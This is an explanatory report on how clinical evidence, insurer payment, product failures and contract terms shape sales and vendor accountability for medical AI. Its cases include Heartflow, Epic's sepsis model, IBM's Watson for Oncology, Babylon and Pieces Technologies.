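In *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups*, Day, Shah and colleagues (2022) examined 224 US companies whose products help to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. Venture investors had put $8.2 billion into them. The researchers gave each company one point for each registered clinical trial and each FDA filing. In the summer of 2021, 98 companies (44%) scored zero and 45 (20%) scored five or more. Thirty-two of the companies with no trials or filings still advertised a measured health benefit on their websites.

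Day and colleagues report no correlation between a company's score and its funding, with an r² of 0.08, meaning that differences in one account for 8% of the differences in the other. "No correlation" is a little too strong, since an r² of 0.08 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, more than chance would usually produce among 224 companies. Better-tested companies may have raised slightly more money, but that would not prove that investors reward evidence, because companies with more money can also afford more trials.

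Marshall, Yurkovic and colleagues (2023), four employees of the virtual care company Included Health, objected to the score in *A Narrow Definition of Clinical Robustness*. They point out that many digital health services don't need FDA clearance, and that some companies publish good research without registering it as a trial, citing their own randomized trial on antibiotic prescribing. They also want the score to credit accreditation and outside checks of a company's methods. They have an interest in a broader score, but they are right that published research should count even if it wasn't registered as a trial. Accreditation deserves less credit because it often covers only procedures.

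The score also gives a failed trial as many points as a successful one, a weakness Day and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore measures how much testing a company has done, and only loosely whether its product works. Companies that sold to employers scored 3.1 on average, those that sold to hospitals and other providers 2.7, and those that sold to insurers 2.0.

More recently, in a survey of 56 venture investors, 73% expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially. Among those with more than five years' experience, 83% did. The survey, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, comes from *Responsible AI: The VC Perspective*, a March 2026 white paper by Nixon and Vromen. The investor network Reframe Venture ran it with two partners between September 2025 and February 2026, according to Fehlinger's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026).

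These investors probably liked the idea already. Reframe Venture invited readers of its newsletter to take part. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes Reframe Venture as a community for responsible investment and its partner, ImpactVC, as a network of impact-focused funds. Reframe Venture hoped for 100 responses, and even a random sample of 56 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The survey covered AI in general and recorded what investors believed, without checking how their companies had performed.

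Few of the venture capitalists surveyed could act on their belief that responsible AI is good business. Only 27% thought they had enough expertise in responsible AI, although 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. Neither this survey nor the start-up data shows whether a successful trial will bring a vendor customers.

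### Which AI services insurers pay for

Insurance claims are closer to sales, because they record individual uses of a product. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the claims of about 16 million US adults for 11 kinds of AI service. Use grew from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but only 8,272 patients, or about one in 1,900, received any of these services over the six years. One service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, made up 75% of use.

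*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar concentration. Only two kinds of AI device had more than 10,000 insurance claims: those that assess coronary artery disease and those that detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes).

Both kinds have good clinical evidence behind them, which seems to support the second premise. But insurance claims cover only services that have a billing code. When a hospital pays for a sepsis alarm or a scribe out of its own budget, the payment doesn't appear in claims data, so the data can't show how well products sell when no insurer pays for them.

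Evidence is also hard to separate from payment, because a vendor needs evidence to get paid. Dogra, Silva and Rajpurkar (2024), in *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*, explain that a service needs FDA authorization, strong evidence and wide use to get a permanent billing code from the American Medical Association. At the end of 2024, only two machine-learning products had such a code, one for coronary blood flow and one for the retina. Each insurer then decides whether to pay, and usually considers how well the product works and what it costs.

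Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has sometimes refused to pay for AI tools because they lacked evidence of benefit. It can give hospitals a temporary extra payment for new technology used on inpatients. Dogra and colleagues report that Medicare approved this payment for Viz.ai's software, which detects blocked arteries in stroke patients. Medicare refused it for a tool that flags possible blood clots in the lungs and another that scores stroke damage, because neither had shown a substantial improvement on existing technology. A trial can therefore bring in sales by convincing an insurer, even if no hospital reads it.

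### Two heart products from one company

Heartflow, a Californian company, sells the coronary blood-flow analysis. Its software builds a three-dimensional model of a patient's arteries from a CT scan and simulates blood flow through them. Doctors use the result to judge whether a narrowed artery needs treatment. Without it, they would often check by threading a catheter into the heart.

The evidence for Heartflow's analysis is unusually good. In a trial of 254 patients described in the company's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), the analysis was right about 86% of arteries, compared with 65% for the scan alone. *Fractional flow reserve derived from computed tomography coronary angiography in the assessment and management of stable chest pain* (Curzen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 British patients to the analysis or to usual care. In the analysis group,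 19% had an invasive examination, compared with 25% in the usual-care group, but their care was no cheaper and they had no fewer serious heart problems. Heartflow (2026) announced in August that an independent, government-funded trial had found that unnecessary invasive procedures fell by nearly half.

Medicare began paying for the analysis in 2018. Zink, Boone and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare*, counted 1,083 claims that year and 12,363 in 2022, though they say they cannot tell how much of the growth Medicare's payments caused. By 2022, only 17% of the hospitals that performed the underlying scan had billed Medicare for the analysis. The hospitals that had done so averaged 438 beds, compared with 241 at those that billed only for the scan, and were more likely to be profitable. All the hospitals could read the same studies, so the difference probably has more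 to do with money, patient numbers and heart specialists than with access to evidence.

Heartflow's second paid product allows a better comparison. It measures plaque, the fatty deposits that narrow arteries, using the same scan and hospital software connection as the company's blood-flow analysis. The FDA cleared it in October 2022, but its permanent billing code took effect only in January 2026, two years after the one for blood-flow analysis. At the end of 2025, 489 of Heartflow's 1,465 US accounts had the plaque product, according to Heartflow (2026). Even so, blood-flow analysis brought in 98% of the company's 2025 revenue.

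Sales of the plaque product then grew quickly. Wallace (2026), in *What Heartflow (HTFL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that the product earned $11.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 16% of Heartflow's revenue. Heartflow expected about 1,300 accounts to have the product by the end of the year and forecast that it would earn $36 million to $37 million in 2026, about ten times the most it could have earned in 2025.

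This growth might have come from more scanning rather than from the new code, since Medicare had more than doubled what it pays hospitals for the scan itself, from $175 to $357, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Heartflow, a leader in AI-powered imaging evaluations, files for IPO*. But more scanning should have helped both products, and Heartflow's forecast implied that the number of blood-flow analyses would grow by only about 37% in the last quarter of 2026. Payment for the plaque product probably explains much of the difference in growth between the two.

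The evidence for the plaque product was improving too. Wallace reports one-year results from more than 6,000 patients. Those whose doctors used the product had 34% fewer serious cardiovascular events than similar patients who had only the scan. The study was not randomized, so other differences in the patients' care may have contributed.

Heartflow had also limited its marketing while few insurers paid, so weak sales before 2026 were partly its own choice. The company says that researchers have tested its products in more than 200 studies, yet it still waited for insurers before selling the plaque product widely.

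### Good evidence and modest use

Retinal screening shows that evidence and a billing code may not be enough to sell medical AI. The software examines photographs of a diabetic patient's eyes and decides, without a doctor, whether the patient should see a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested one such product at ten clinics and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%.

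*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group within six months.

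Despite these results, retinal screening is much less common than blood-flow analysis in Zhang and colleagues' data. Although diabetes is very common, retinal screening and all other services except blood-flow analysis were used a combined 3,558 times in six years.

One possible reason is how Medicare sets its fees, which cover a doctor's work and the costs of running a practice. Dogra and colleagues explain that autonomous software involves no work by a doctor, so that part of the fee is zero, and that the software's cost fits poorly into the other part. The product also adds work for a clinic, because somebody has to photograph the patient's eyes with a special camera. By contrast, a hospital that already performs heart scans can send them to Heartflow without buying another scanner.

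### The mammography software that spread anyway

Computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, sold well without good evidence that it helped. The FDA approved the first product in 1998, and Medicare increased its payment for the software in 2002. *How Widely Is Computer-Aided Detection Used in Screening and Diagnostic Mammography?* (Rao et al., 2010) reports that the software was used in 39% of Medicare screening mammograms in 2004 and 74% in 2008.

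The first buyers had some evidence of benefit. *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001) reported that the software increased the number of cancers found by 19.5% among 12,860 women at one breast centre. Two much larger studies later found no such benefit.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 facilities, seven of which began using the software during the study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared mammograms that radiologists read with the software to those they read without it. The table gives the first study's results for the seven facilities before and after they adopted the software.

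| | Fenton and colleagues: before → after | Lehman and colleagues: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms in the whole study | 429,345 | 625,625 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% → 84.0% | 87.3% → 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% → 87.2% | 91.4% → 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 → 4.20 | 4.1 → 4.1 |

Chance could explain the rise in sensitivity that Fenton and colleagues found, but not the fall in specificity. The seven facilities also performed 19.7% more biopsies after they adopted the software. Lehman and colleagues found no improvement on any of the three measures. Among the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it.

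Hospitals could reasonably have doubted the 2007 study at first, because it covered early software and film mammograms, and radiologists may have needed more time to learn how to use the marks. But eight years later, Lehman and colleagues reported that US radiologists still used the software for most screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year. The product had stayed on the market despite a large study with a bad result, while insurers continued to pay for it. Modern breast-screening AI works differently, so these results are weak evidence about its accuracy.

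This history is a problem for the second premise, because the evidence was public and the buyers were specialists. Each practice could collect the extra payment without finding any more cancers. The women who had needless biopsies suffered much of the harm.

### Scribes sold before the trials

Ambient scribes have spread faster than any of these products, reaching most US hospitals by 2025, even though no insurer pays separately for them. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), which drew on a task force of health systems, vendors and investors, counted about 60 scribe products in use by March 2025. The institute, which evaluates health technology, could name no other recent technology that had spread so fast without a legal requirement.

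The health systems mainly wanted to reduce clinician burnout. One executive said that the doctors were "immensely happy", that this was "enough of a strategy early on", and that the financial return could wait.

Early evidence that AI scribes reduce burnout was encouraging but weak. Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, reported a 40% relative fall in burnout in a six-week pilot with 223 survey responses. MultiCare, in Washington state, reported a 63% reduction. Both figures came from surveys of clinicians who had tried a scribe, and people who like a new tool may be more willing to answer questions about it. There was less evidence that scribes saved time. A study of 112 primary care clinicians at Atrium Health found no meaningful saving across the group, while a study at Stanford found a modest one.

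Fit with existing software influenced which scribe a health system bought. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that some chose Microsoft's because they already used other Microsoft products and wanted a simpler installation. One vendor, Commure, gave its scribe away to customers who used its billing tools. Mass General Brigham did compare two scribes, in a test with 800 clinicians, but found so little difference that it kept both.

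Randomized trials came after scribes were already common. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a trial that assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's scribe, one from the smaller company Nabla, or neither. Doctors with Nabla's scribe spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those with no scribe. Those with Microsoft's spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are far below the 28% that McLeod Health measured among its heavier users.

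The results for burnout were better. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (2025), Afshar and colleagues gave 66 clinicians in Wisconsin and Illinois access to Abridge's scribe at randomly chosen times. The clinicians reported less exhaustion when they had the scribe, but they knew when they had it, so their hopes for it may have affected their answers.

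Early buyers seem to have been right about burnout but too hopeful about time savings. They could judge burnout without trials because a clinician can tell within weeks whether she goes home less tired. This supports the second premise for qualities that users can feel for themselves, but it doesn't show that buyers reward accurate notes. The chance of higher billing may also have attracted some buyers.

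### What evidence adds

None of these products sold widely on evidence alone. Mammography software spread because insurers paid for it, even though it didn't help, and relieving tired staff was enough for scribes to spread. Evidence seems to have increased sales most where it persuaded insurers to pay, as it did for Heartflow.

In that position, a trial can be an excellent investment. In the third quarter of 2026, Heartflow earned about $740 in revenue for each case it analysed and kept about $620 of that after production costs. At that rate, a $3 million trial pays for itself if it brings in about 4,800 extra cases, which is about 5% of the 98,155 cases Heartflow analysed that quarter.

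The vendor of a sepsis alarm can't make the same calculation, because no insurer pays for each alarm. It has to use its trial to persuade hospitals one at a time, and each hospital will also consider the price and whether the alarm works inside its record system. If a rival's alarm comes with the record system at no extra charge, the trial would have to show a large advantage to change many hospitals' decisions. Hospitals could make such trials worthwhile for vendors by requiring them before they buy, as insurers sometimes do before they pay.

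Evidence of benefit may matter more when products are otherwise alike. The Peterson Health Technology Institute describes basic scribes as increasingly interchangeable and cheap to replace, so a hospital could act on a trial like the one in Los Angeles without much disruption. If Nabla won customers from Microsoft because of that trial, that would be good evidence for the second premise. But a hospital might still prefer Microsoft's scribe for its other features, much as McLeod's doctors chose the vendor whose notes had come second.

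Sales histories may also understate the effect of evidence, because they leave out tools that vendors abandoned after a disappointing trial or that hospitals rejected after a silent trial. These decisions protect patients, but they are rarely public, so nobody knows how common they are.

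## What happens to vendors whose products fail

Even if proof of benefit wins few customers, vendors might stay reliable for fear of losing the customers they have. The second premise is that buyers punish failure as well as reward success. We can test whether they punish failure by looking at four products that became known for their faults: a cancer adviser, a sepsis alarm, a symptom checker and a tool that summarizes patient records.

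### IBM's Watson for Oncology

IBM built its Watson computer to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, where it beat the best human player in 2011. The company then turned to health care, which its chief executive called "our moon shot" (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*). Watson for Oncology, which went on sale in about 2014, recommended treatments after a hospital entered a cancer patient's details. IBM charged $200 to $1,000 per patient, and one of its sales representatives said Watson could find "even new approaches" to cancer care.

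*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT that Scientific American republished, explained that a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had trained Watson to recommend the treatments they preferred. The software did not learn from whether patients lived or died. Some buyers misunderstood this. The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, which later earned the first Joint Commission certificate for responsible AI, thought Watson drew on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best.

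IBM chose not to let outside scientists test whether Watson improved care. Most studies measured only how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. Agreement reached 96% for some cancers in some countries, but only about 33% at a hospital in Copenhagen, which decided not to buy it. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor, told STAT that IBM had little to gain from a trial because hospitals were already using the product. A good result would probably not help sales much, he said, while a mediocre one would be bad news for the whole company.

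In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous summer. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), Watson had recommended giving a man with severe bleeding a treatment whose label warned against its use in such patients. Doctors at hospitals that were helping to promote Watson had privately told IBM it was not useful for treating patients. One doctor said his Florida hospital had bought Watson "for marketing" and couldn't use it for most cases.

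IBM and some of its customers therefore knew about the problem within roughly three years of the launch, but other hospitals learned of these complaints only when the slides leaked a year later. Sales may have grown in the meantime. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology in September 2017, and by July 2018 IBM claimed 230, although the two counts may not cover the same products.

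IBM shelved the product at the end of 2020, more than three years after STAT's first report. Lohr writes that the company had also spent more than $4 billion on acquisitions for its Watson Health division. IBM sold part of the division in 2022 for more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *IBM Sells Some Watson Health Assets for More Than $1 Billion* (2022). Ridley notes in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* that the sale covered data and analytics but not the core Watson AI. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure what bad cancer advice cost IBM.

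MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston, spent $62 million on a Watson adviser before abandoning it in 2016, so the customer bore much of the cost of the failure. Critics often cite this case too, but IBM says it was a separate project. The adviser had trouble reading doctors' notes and lost access to patient data when the hospital changed its record system. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* points out that a University of Texas audit examined how MD Anderson had managed the project, not whether the software worked.

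Fortune (2018) reported that Watson's unsafe recommendations had harmed no patients, and Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendations had arisen only in testing. But harm would be hardest to notice where doctors depended on Watson most. At a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Their patients may well have received better care than generalists could have given alone, but nobody there could tell them when the advice was wrong.

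### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018 and told customers that its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone published an independent test. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose own hospitals used the model, published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Across 38,455 hospital stays, they found an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

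The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alarms in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors were already treating most of those. It caught 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and the hospital would have had to respond to alarms about 38 patients to find each one.

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as customers are supposed to, and had set a low threshold for alarms. It also denied keeping the model secret, saying customers could see the full formula, according to Fierce Healthcare. The threshold argument is weak because a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more patients, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The tuning argument is stronger. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a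 Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the same model gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so it may have worked as advertised at some hospitals.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as predicting sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alarms that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

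Epic released a new version in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that work on it had begun in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, so we can't assume that the criticism prompted it (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four health systems that had each tuned the new one to their own patients, and found the new one better.

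| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The revised model still produced 21 to 35 alarms for every one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

Epic seems to have lost very little. In 2021 it had 170 customers for the sepsis model. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 organizations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one, making at least 195 in all. These counts miss some of the dissatisfaction, because hospitals turned the alarms off or doctors stopped paying attention to them, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. But even three years after Epic released a better version, about half of the users had not moved to it.

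Sales of Epic's record system did not suffer either. The company made its largest net gain in hospitals on record in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth*. In 2025 it gained another 77 hospitals and lost one customer (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*).

The Michigan study did not measure harm to patients. Doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of the patients the model missed, so those patients were not necessarily worse off than they would have been without the model. The false alarms also took up staff time. One clinician told MedCity News (2021) that warnings about a patient with lung disease appeared two or three times a day and left nurses wondering whether they were failing him.

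### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon, a British company, offered the public a symptom-checking chatbot and video appointments with doctors. According to *Deceptive Stories About Scale* (2026), its posters promised that people could "see the doctor NOW", and it presented its AI as faster and more efficient than doctors. In 2017 it launched GP at Hand, an online service through which patients could see an NHS family doctor.

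David Watkins, a cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, tried Babylon's chatbot and posted videos on Twitter, under a pseudonym, that he said showed it missing warning signs of serious illness. *Row over Babylon's chatbot shows lack of regulation* (2020) reports that he revealed his name in February 2020. Babylon called him a "troll" who had posted thousands of misleading attacks, an accusation he denied (Prospect). Later that year Babylon announced that the UK's medicines and devices regulator was reclassifying its products. The regulator was also investigating how the company was run, according to the London School of Economics.

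Babylon kept bidding for larger NHS contracts. One was to serve Wolverhampton, a city of about 300,000 people, but only 5,000 registered. The contract ended in 2022, eight years early, and the company lost $221.4 million that year. A merger then fell through, the New York Stock Exchange delisted its shares, and its businesses on both sides of the Atlantic became insolvent in August 2023. Investors had once valued the company at $2 billion, according to the business school INSEAD.

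A more accurate chatbot might have made little difference to Babylon's losses. INSEAD's case study connects the bankruptcy with years of warnings that Babylon had not tested its technology properly, but more than three years passed between Watkins's public criticism and the collapse. Medical Device Network says both the chatbot and the medical practice struggled to bring in revenue, and it quotes an analyst who blamed rising interest rates as well as consumers' doubts about effectiveness and privacy. GP at Hand still had 100,000 patients when Babylon failed, according to UKTN's *Digital health firm Babylon puts two divisions into administration* (2023). Those patients could judge for themselves whether appointments were quick and convenient.

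The danger to patients was that someone with heart attack symptoms might stay at home because of the chatbot's advice. Nobody knows how often this happened. Such a patient might never learn that the advice was wrong, and their doctor might not find out that they had asked a chatbot.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells hospitals software that summarizes patient records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised rates below 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for both "critical" and "severe" hallucinations, meaning things the AI made up. In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced that his investigators had found that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals (Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*).

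A single hospital would have struggled to check such a claim. If the rate is per summary, it would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. At 100 summaries a day, this would take more than eight years. The hospital could disprove a badly exaggerated claim sooner, because if the true rate were ten times the advertised one, a severe error should occur about every 100 days. But staff would have to compare every summary with the full record, and Pieces marketed its software as doing this paperwork so that doctors and nurses "don't have to".

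Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It paid no money but signed an agreement about its future marketing. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the company must clearly disclose what its accuracy measures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one if Pieces asks (The HIPAA Journal). Publicity was probably the main immediate penalty, and Pieces complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement.

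At least four Texas hospitals used the software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Pieces said that the agreement covered only the software's hallucination rate, so it provides little evidence about whether a false summary ever led to the wrong treatment.

### What cost the vendors business

The four vendors' losses had different causes, and poor performance was clearly an important one only for Watson.

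| | Who made the problem public | How easily customers could leave | Most likely cause of the vendor's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | Journalists, using customers' complaints | Easily, since hospitals paid per patient | Poor performance, and the cost of fitting Watson into hospitals' work |
| Epic's sepsis model | Researchers at a customer's hospital | Easy to turn off the alarm, very hard to replace the record system | Little visible loss |
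| Babylon | A doctor with no stake in the product | Easily for the public; the NHS had signed a long contract | Costs far above revenue |
| Pieces | A state attorney general | Depended on each hospital's contract | Legal action and the publicity it brought |

Khan and colleagues' prediction that untrustworthy companies will lose business, funding and reputation fits Watson best and Epic worst. Watson's users were mostly cancer specialists, who could compare its advice with their own judgement and stop paying if they found it useless. Epic's customers had a peer-reviewed study, which is better evidence than most buyers get, but the company kept growing. With only four cases, we can't be sure that the difficulty of switching explains the difference. But the reputation formula would lead us to expect this, since exposure deters a vendor only if it puts a large part of the vendor's profits at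 risk.

Even when customers found the fault, other buyers did not necessarily hear about it. Watson's critics inside hospitals complained to IBM while some of those hospitals were promoting the product. A hospital that has publicly praised a product has a reason to keep quiet about its disappointment. The Michigan researchers did publish, but academics get credit for publishing and most hospitals don't. Much of what the market reacted to came from journalists, researchers, a persistent doctor and a state official.

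The problems also took a long time to become public. About three years passed between the launch of Watson for Oncology and STAT's first report, and about as long between the release of Epic's model and the Michigan study. The prospect of exposure that far off does little to deter a start-up that may run out of money first.

Complaints may improve a product even when customers don't leave. Epic changed its definition of sepsis to an international standard, and the company says doctors from leading health organizations helped it decide. Patients at hospitals that installed the new version probably benefited, even though Epic had suffered no obvious commercial harm.

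### When one vendor's failure hurts the others

A vendor's failure can also hurt its competitors. The economist Jean Tirole explained why in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). Buyers who can see only part of a seller's record judge the seller partly by the group it belongs to. A group with a bad reputation can struggle to recover, because buyers distrust even its honest members. Those members then gain less from being honest, and some stop being honest. New members can inherit a bad reputation from members who left long ago.

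When vendors share a reputation, each is tempted to let the others pay to maintain it. Suppose 60 companies sell AI scribes that hospitals can't tell apart, and a scandal over one of them costs the whole group $60 million in sales, or $1 million each. A vendor that saves $2 million by cutting its testing comes out ahead even if it is certain to cause the scandal, while the other 59 lose $59 million between them.

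The same arithmetic gives the industry a reason to regulate itself. All 60 vendors could be better off under an enforced rule requiring each to do the testing. A company with half the market has the most to gain from such a rule, because it would bear $30 million of the loss. This may be one reason Microsoft and Google joined the Coalition for Health AI early. But an industry can also protect its shared reputation by keeping failures quiet, which is cheaper than preventing them.

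Experiments suggest that people blame AI as a class. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a study by Richardson and colleagues in which people used several unrelated algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use the others, which Richardson and colleagues called the "one bad apple" effect.

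People seem to generalise in this way more about machines than about humans. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Longoni and colleagues that an AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a person's failure lowered their opinion of other people. Manoli and colleagues also ran two experiments on moral judgements. After participants saw one AI behave harmfully, their distrust spread to AIs in general, more strongly than distrust of one human spread to other humans.

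Biswas and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy also carry over from one use to another. They had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with a different accuracy for each task. Participants who finished one task believing the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate when they started the next. They also changed their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence justified. If hospital staff think the same way, a bad sepsis alarm could make them doubt Epic's deterioration index, which did about as well as advertised in outside tests. They might also be too slow to notice if the sepsis alarm improved.

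Hospital buyers have more at stake than people in an experiment, and they know which company sold the faulty product. Some may move to a competitor rather than lose trust in all similar products. The history of sepsis software suggests that both reactions are possible. STAT says the "bottom fell out" of sepsis prediction in general after the trouble with Epic's first model, but start-ups are now testing rival products in health systems. One of them, Bayesian Health, has FDA clearance for its sepsis device. Epic's tool never had to go through FDA review, so clearance may help Bayesian Health persuade hospitals not to judge it by Epic's record.

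### The failures nobody found

Any list of known failures leaves out the ones that nobody detected. Suppose 100 products have serious faults, the faults in ten of them become public, and five of those ten lose most of their customers. Someone who studies only the public cases will conclude that half of all faulty products lose most of their customers, when the true figure could be as low as 5%. The figure could be above 5%, because hospitals sometimes drop a bad product without telling anyone.

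Each of the four products had something that made its faults easier to find. Watson was famous enough for journalists to spend months investigating it. Epic's model ran in a university hospital with researchers who could analyse tens of thousands of stays. Anyone with a phone could test Babylon's chatbot, and Pieces had advertised a figure precise enough for a state to challenge. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that no formal system was monitoring the safety or performance of Epic's tool across hospitals. If a little-known risk predictor at small hospitals misses as many patients as Epic's did, its customers may never find out and drop it.

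## Putting reliability into the contract

A hospital can write a penalty for failure into its contract instead of relying on the vendor's fear of losing business. Reputation deters a vendor only if buyers find out about a failure and leave because of it soon enough for the vendor to care. A contract can make the vendor pay for a failure at one hospital, even if that hospital stays and no other hospital hears about it. Somebody still has to detect the failure, so the contract also needs a test.

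The vendor can give a warranty, which is a binding promise about the product, such as how accurate it will be. It can also give an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims, such as a lawsuit by a patient.

### Promising a level of accuracy

Most AI vendors expressly refuse to warrant that their product's outputs will be accurate, according to *Essential Checklist*, a guide for hospitals by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. A vendor may instead warrant that the software will substantially match its documentation, a performance warranty described in Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026). This warranty is of little use to a hospital if the documentation gives no accuracy figure.

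Vendors have a fair reason to be cautious about promising accuracy, because it depends partly on patients and records they don't control. Epic's deterioration index, for example, did better at some hospitals than at others. If Epic had promised every hospital the average performance, it would have breached some of those contracts through no fault of its own. But vendors also know far more than hospitals about where their products fail, and a vendor that promises nothing can keep that knowledge to itself.

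Epstein Becker Green recommends replacing broad guarantees of accuracy with specific measures. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* includes a sample clause of this kind, in which the vendor warrants the accuracy figures in an exhibit to the contract and can't change them without the customer's consent. The hospital remains responsible for clinical decisions, while the vendor is liable for outputs that miss the agreed standard. Thompson Coburn notes that the final wording of a warranty depends on each side's bargaining power.

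A local acceptance test can help the two sides agree on a realistic figure. The vendor runs the software on the hospital's patients, and the hospital commits to the full contract only if the product passes. Hospitals want this test because a vendor's figures may not hold for their patients. Vendors have reason to resist it because it delays their revenue and the hospital's poor records may cause the product to fail.

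The Health Sector Coordinating Council's 2026 guide lists acceptance-test requirements as an implementation task, to be done after the contract negotiation. A hospital would do better to settle them before signing, because a vendor with a signed contract has little reason to agree to a demanding test. One of the guide's sample clauses requires the vendor's written approval for full use of the product after a pilot, but doesn't mention the hospital's approval.

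### Monitoring and updates

A product that passes its acceptance test may get worse later. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that hospitals generally want developers to monitor products for this, because flaws in an opaque system are hard to identify from outside. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

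Neither the vendor nor the hospital can monitor the AI well alone. The vendor can compare many hospitals, but each hospital knows what happened to its own patients. A sensible contract would require the hospital to share those outcomes and the vendor to report any decline in performance. Epstein Becker Green recommends deadlines for both reporting a decline and fixing it.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clause requires vendors to give 30 days' notice of planned updates, with detailed release notes. The vendor must install the new version in a test environment first, and the hospital may delay the update, reject it or return to the old version. Hospitals want these rights because an update can make their local test results out of date. Vendors would rather update everyone at once, because if each customer could refuse, a vendor might have to maintain several old versions,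 some with known faults.

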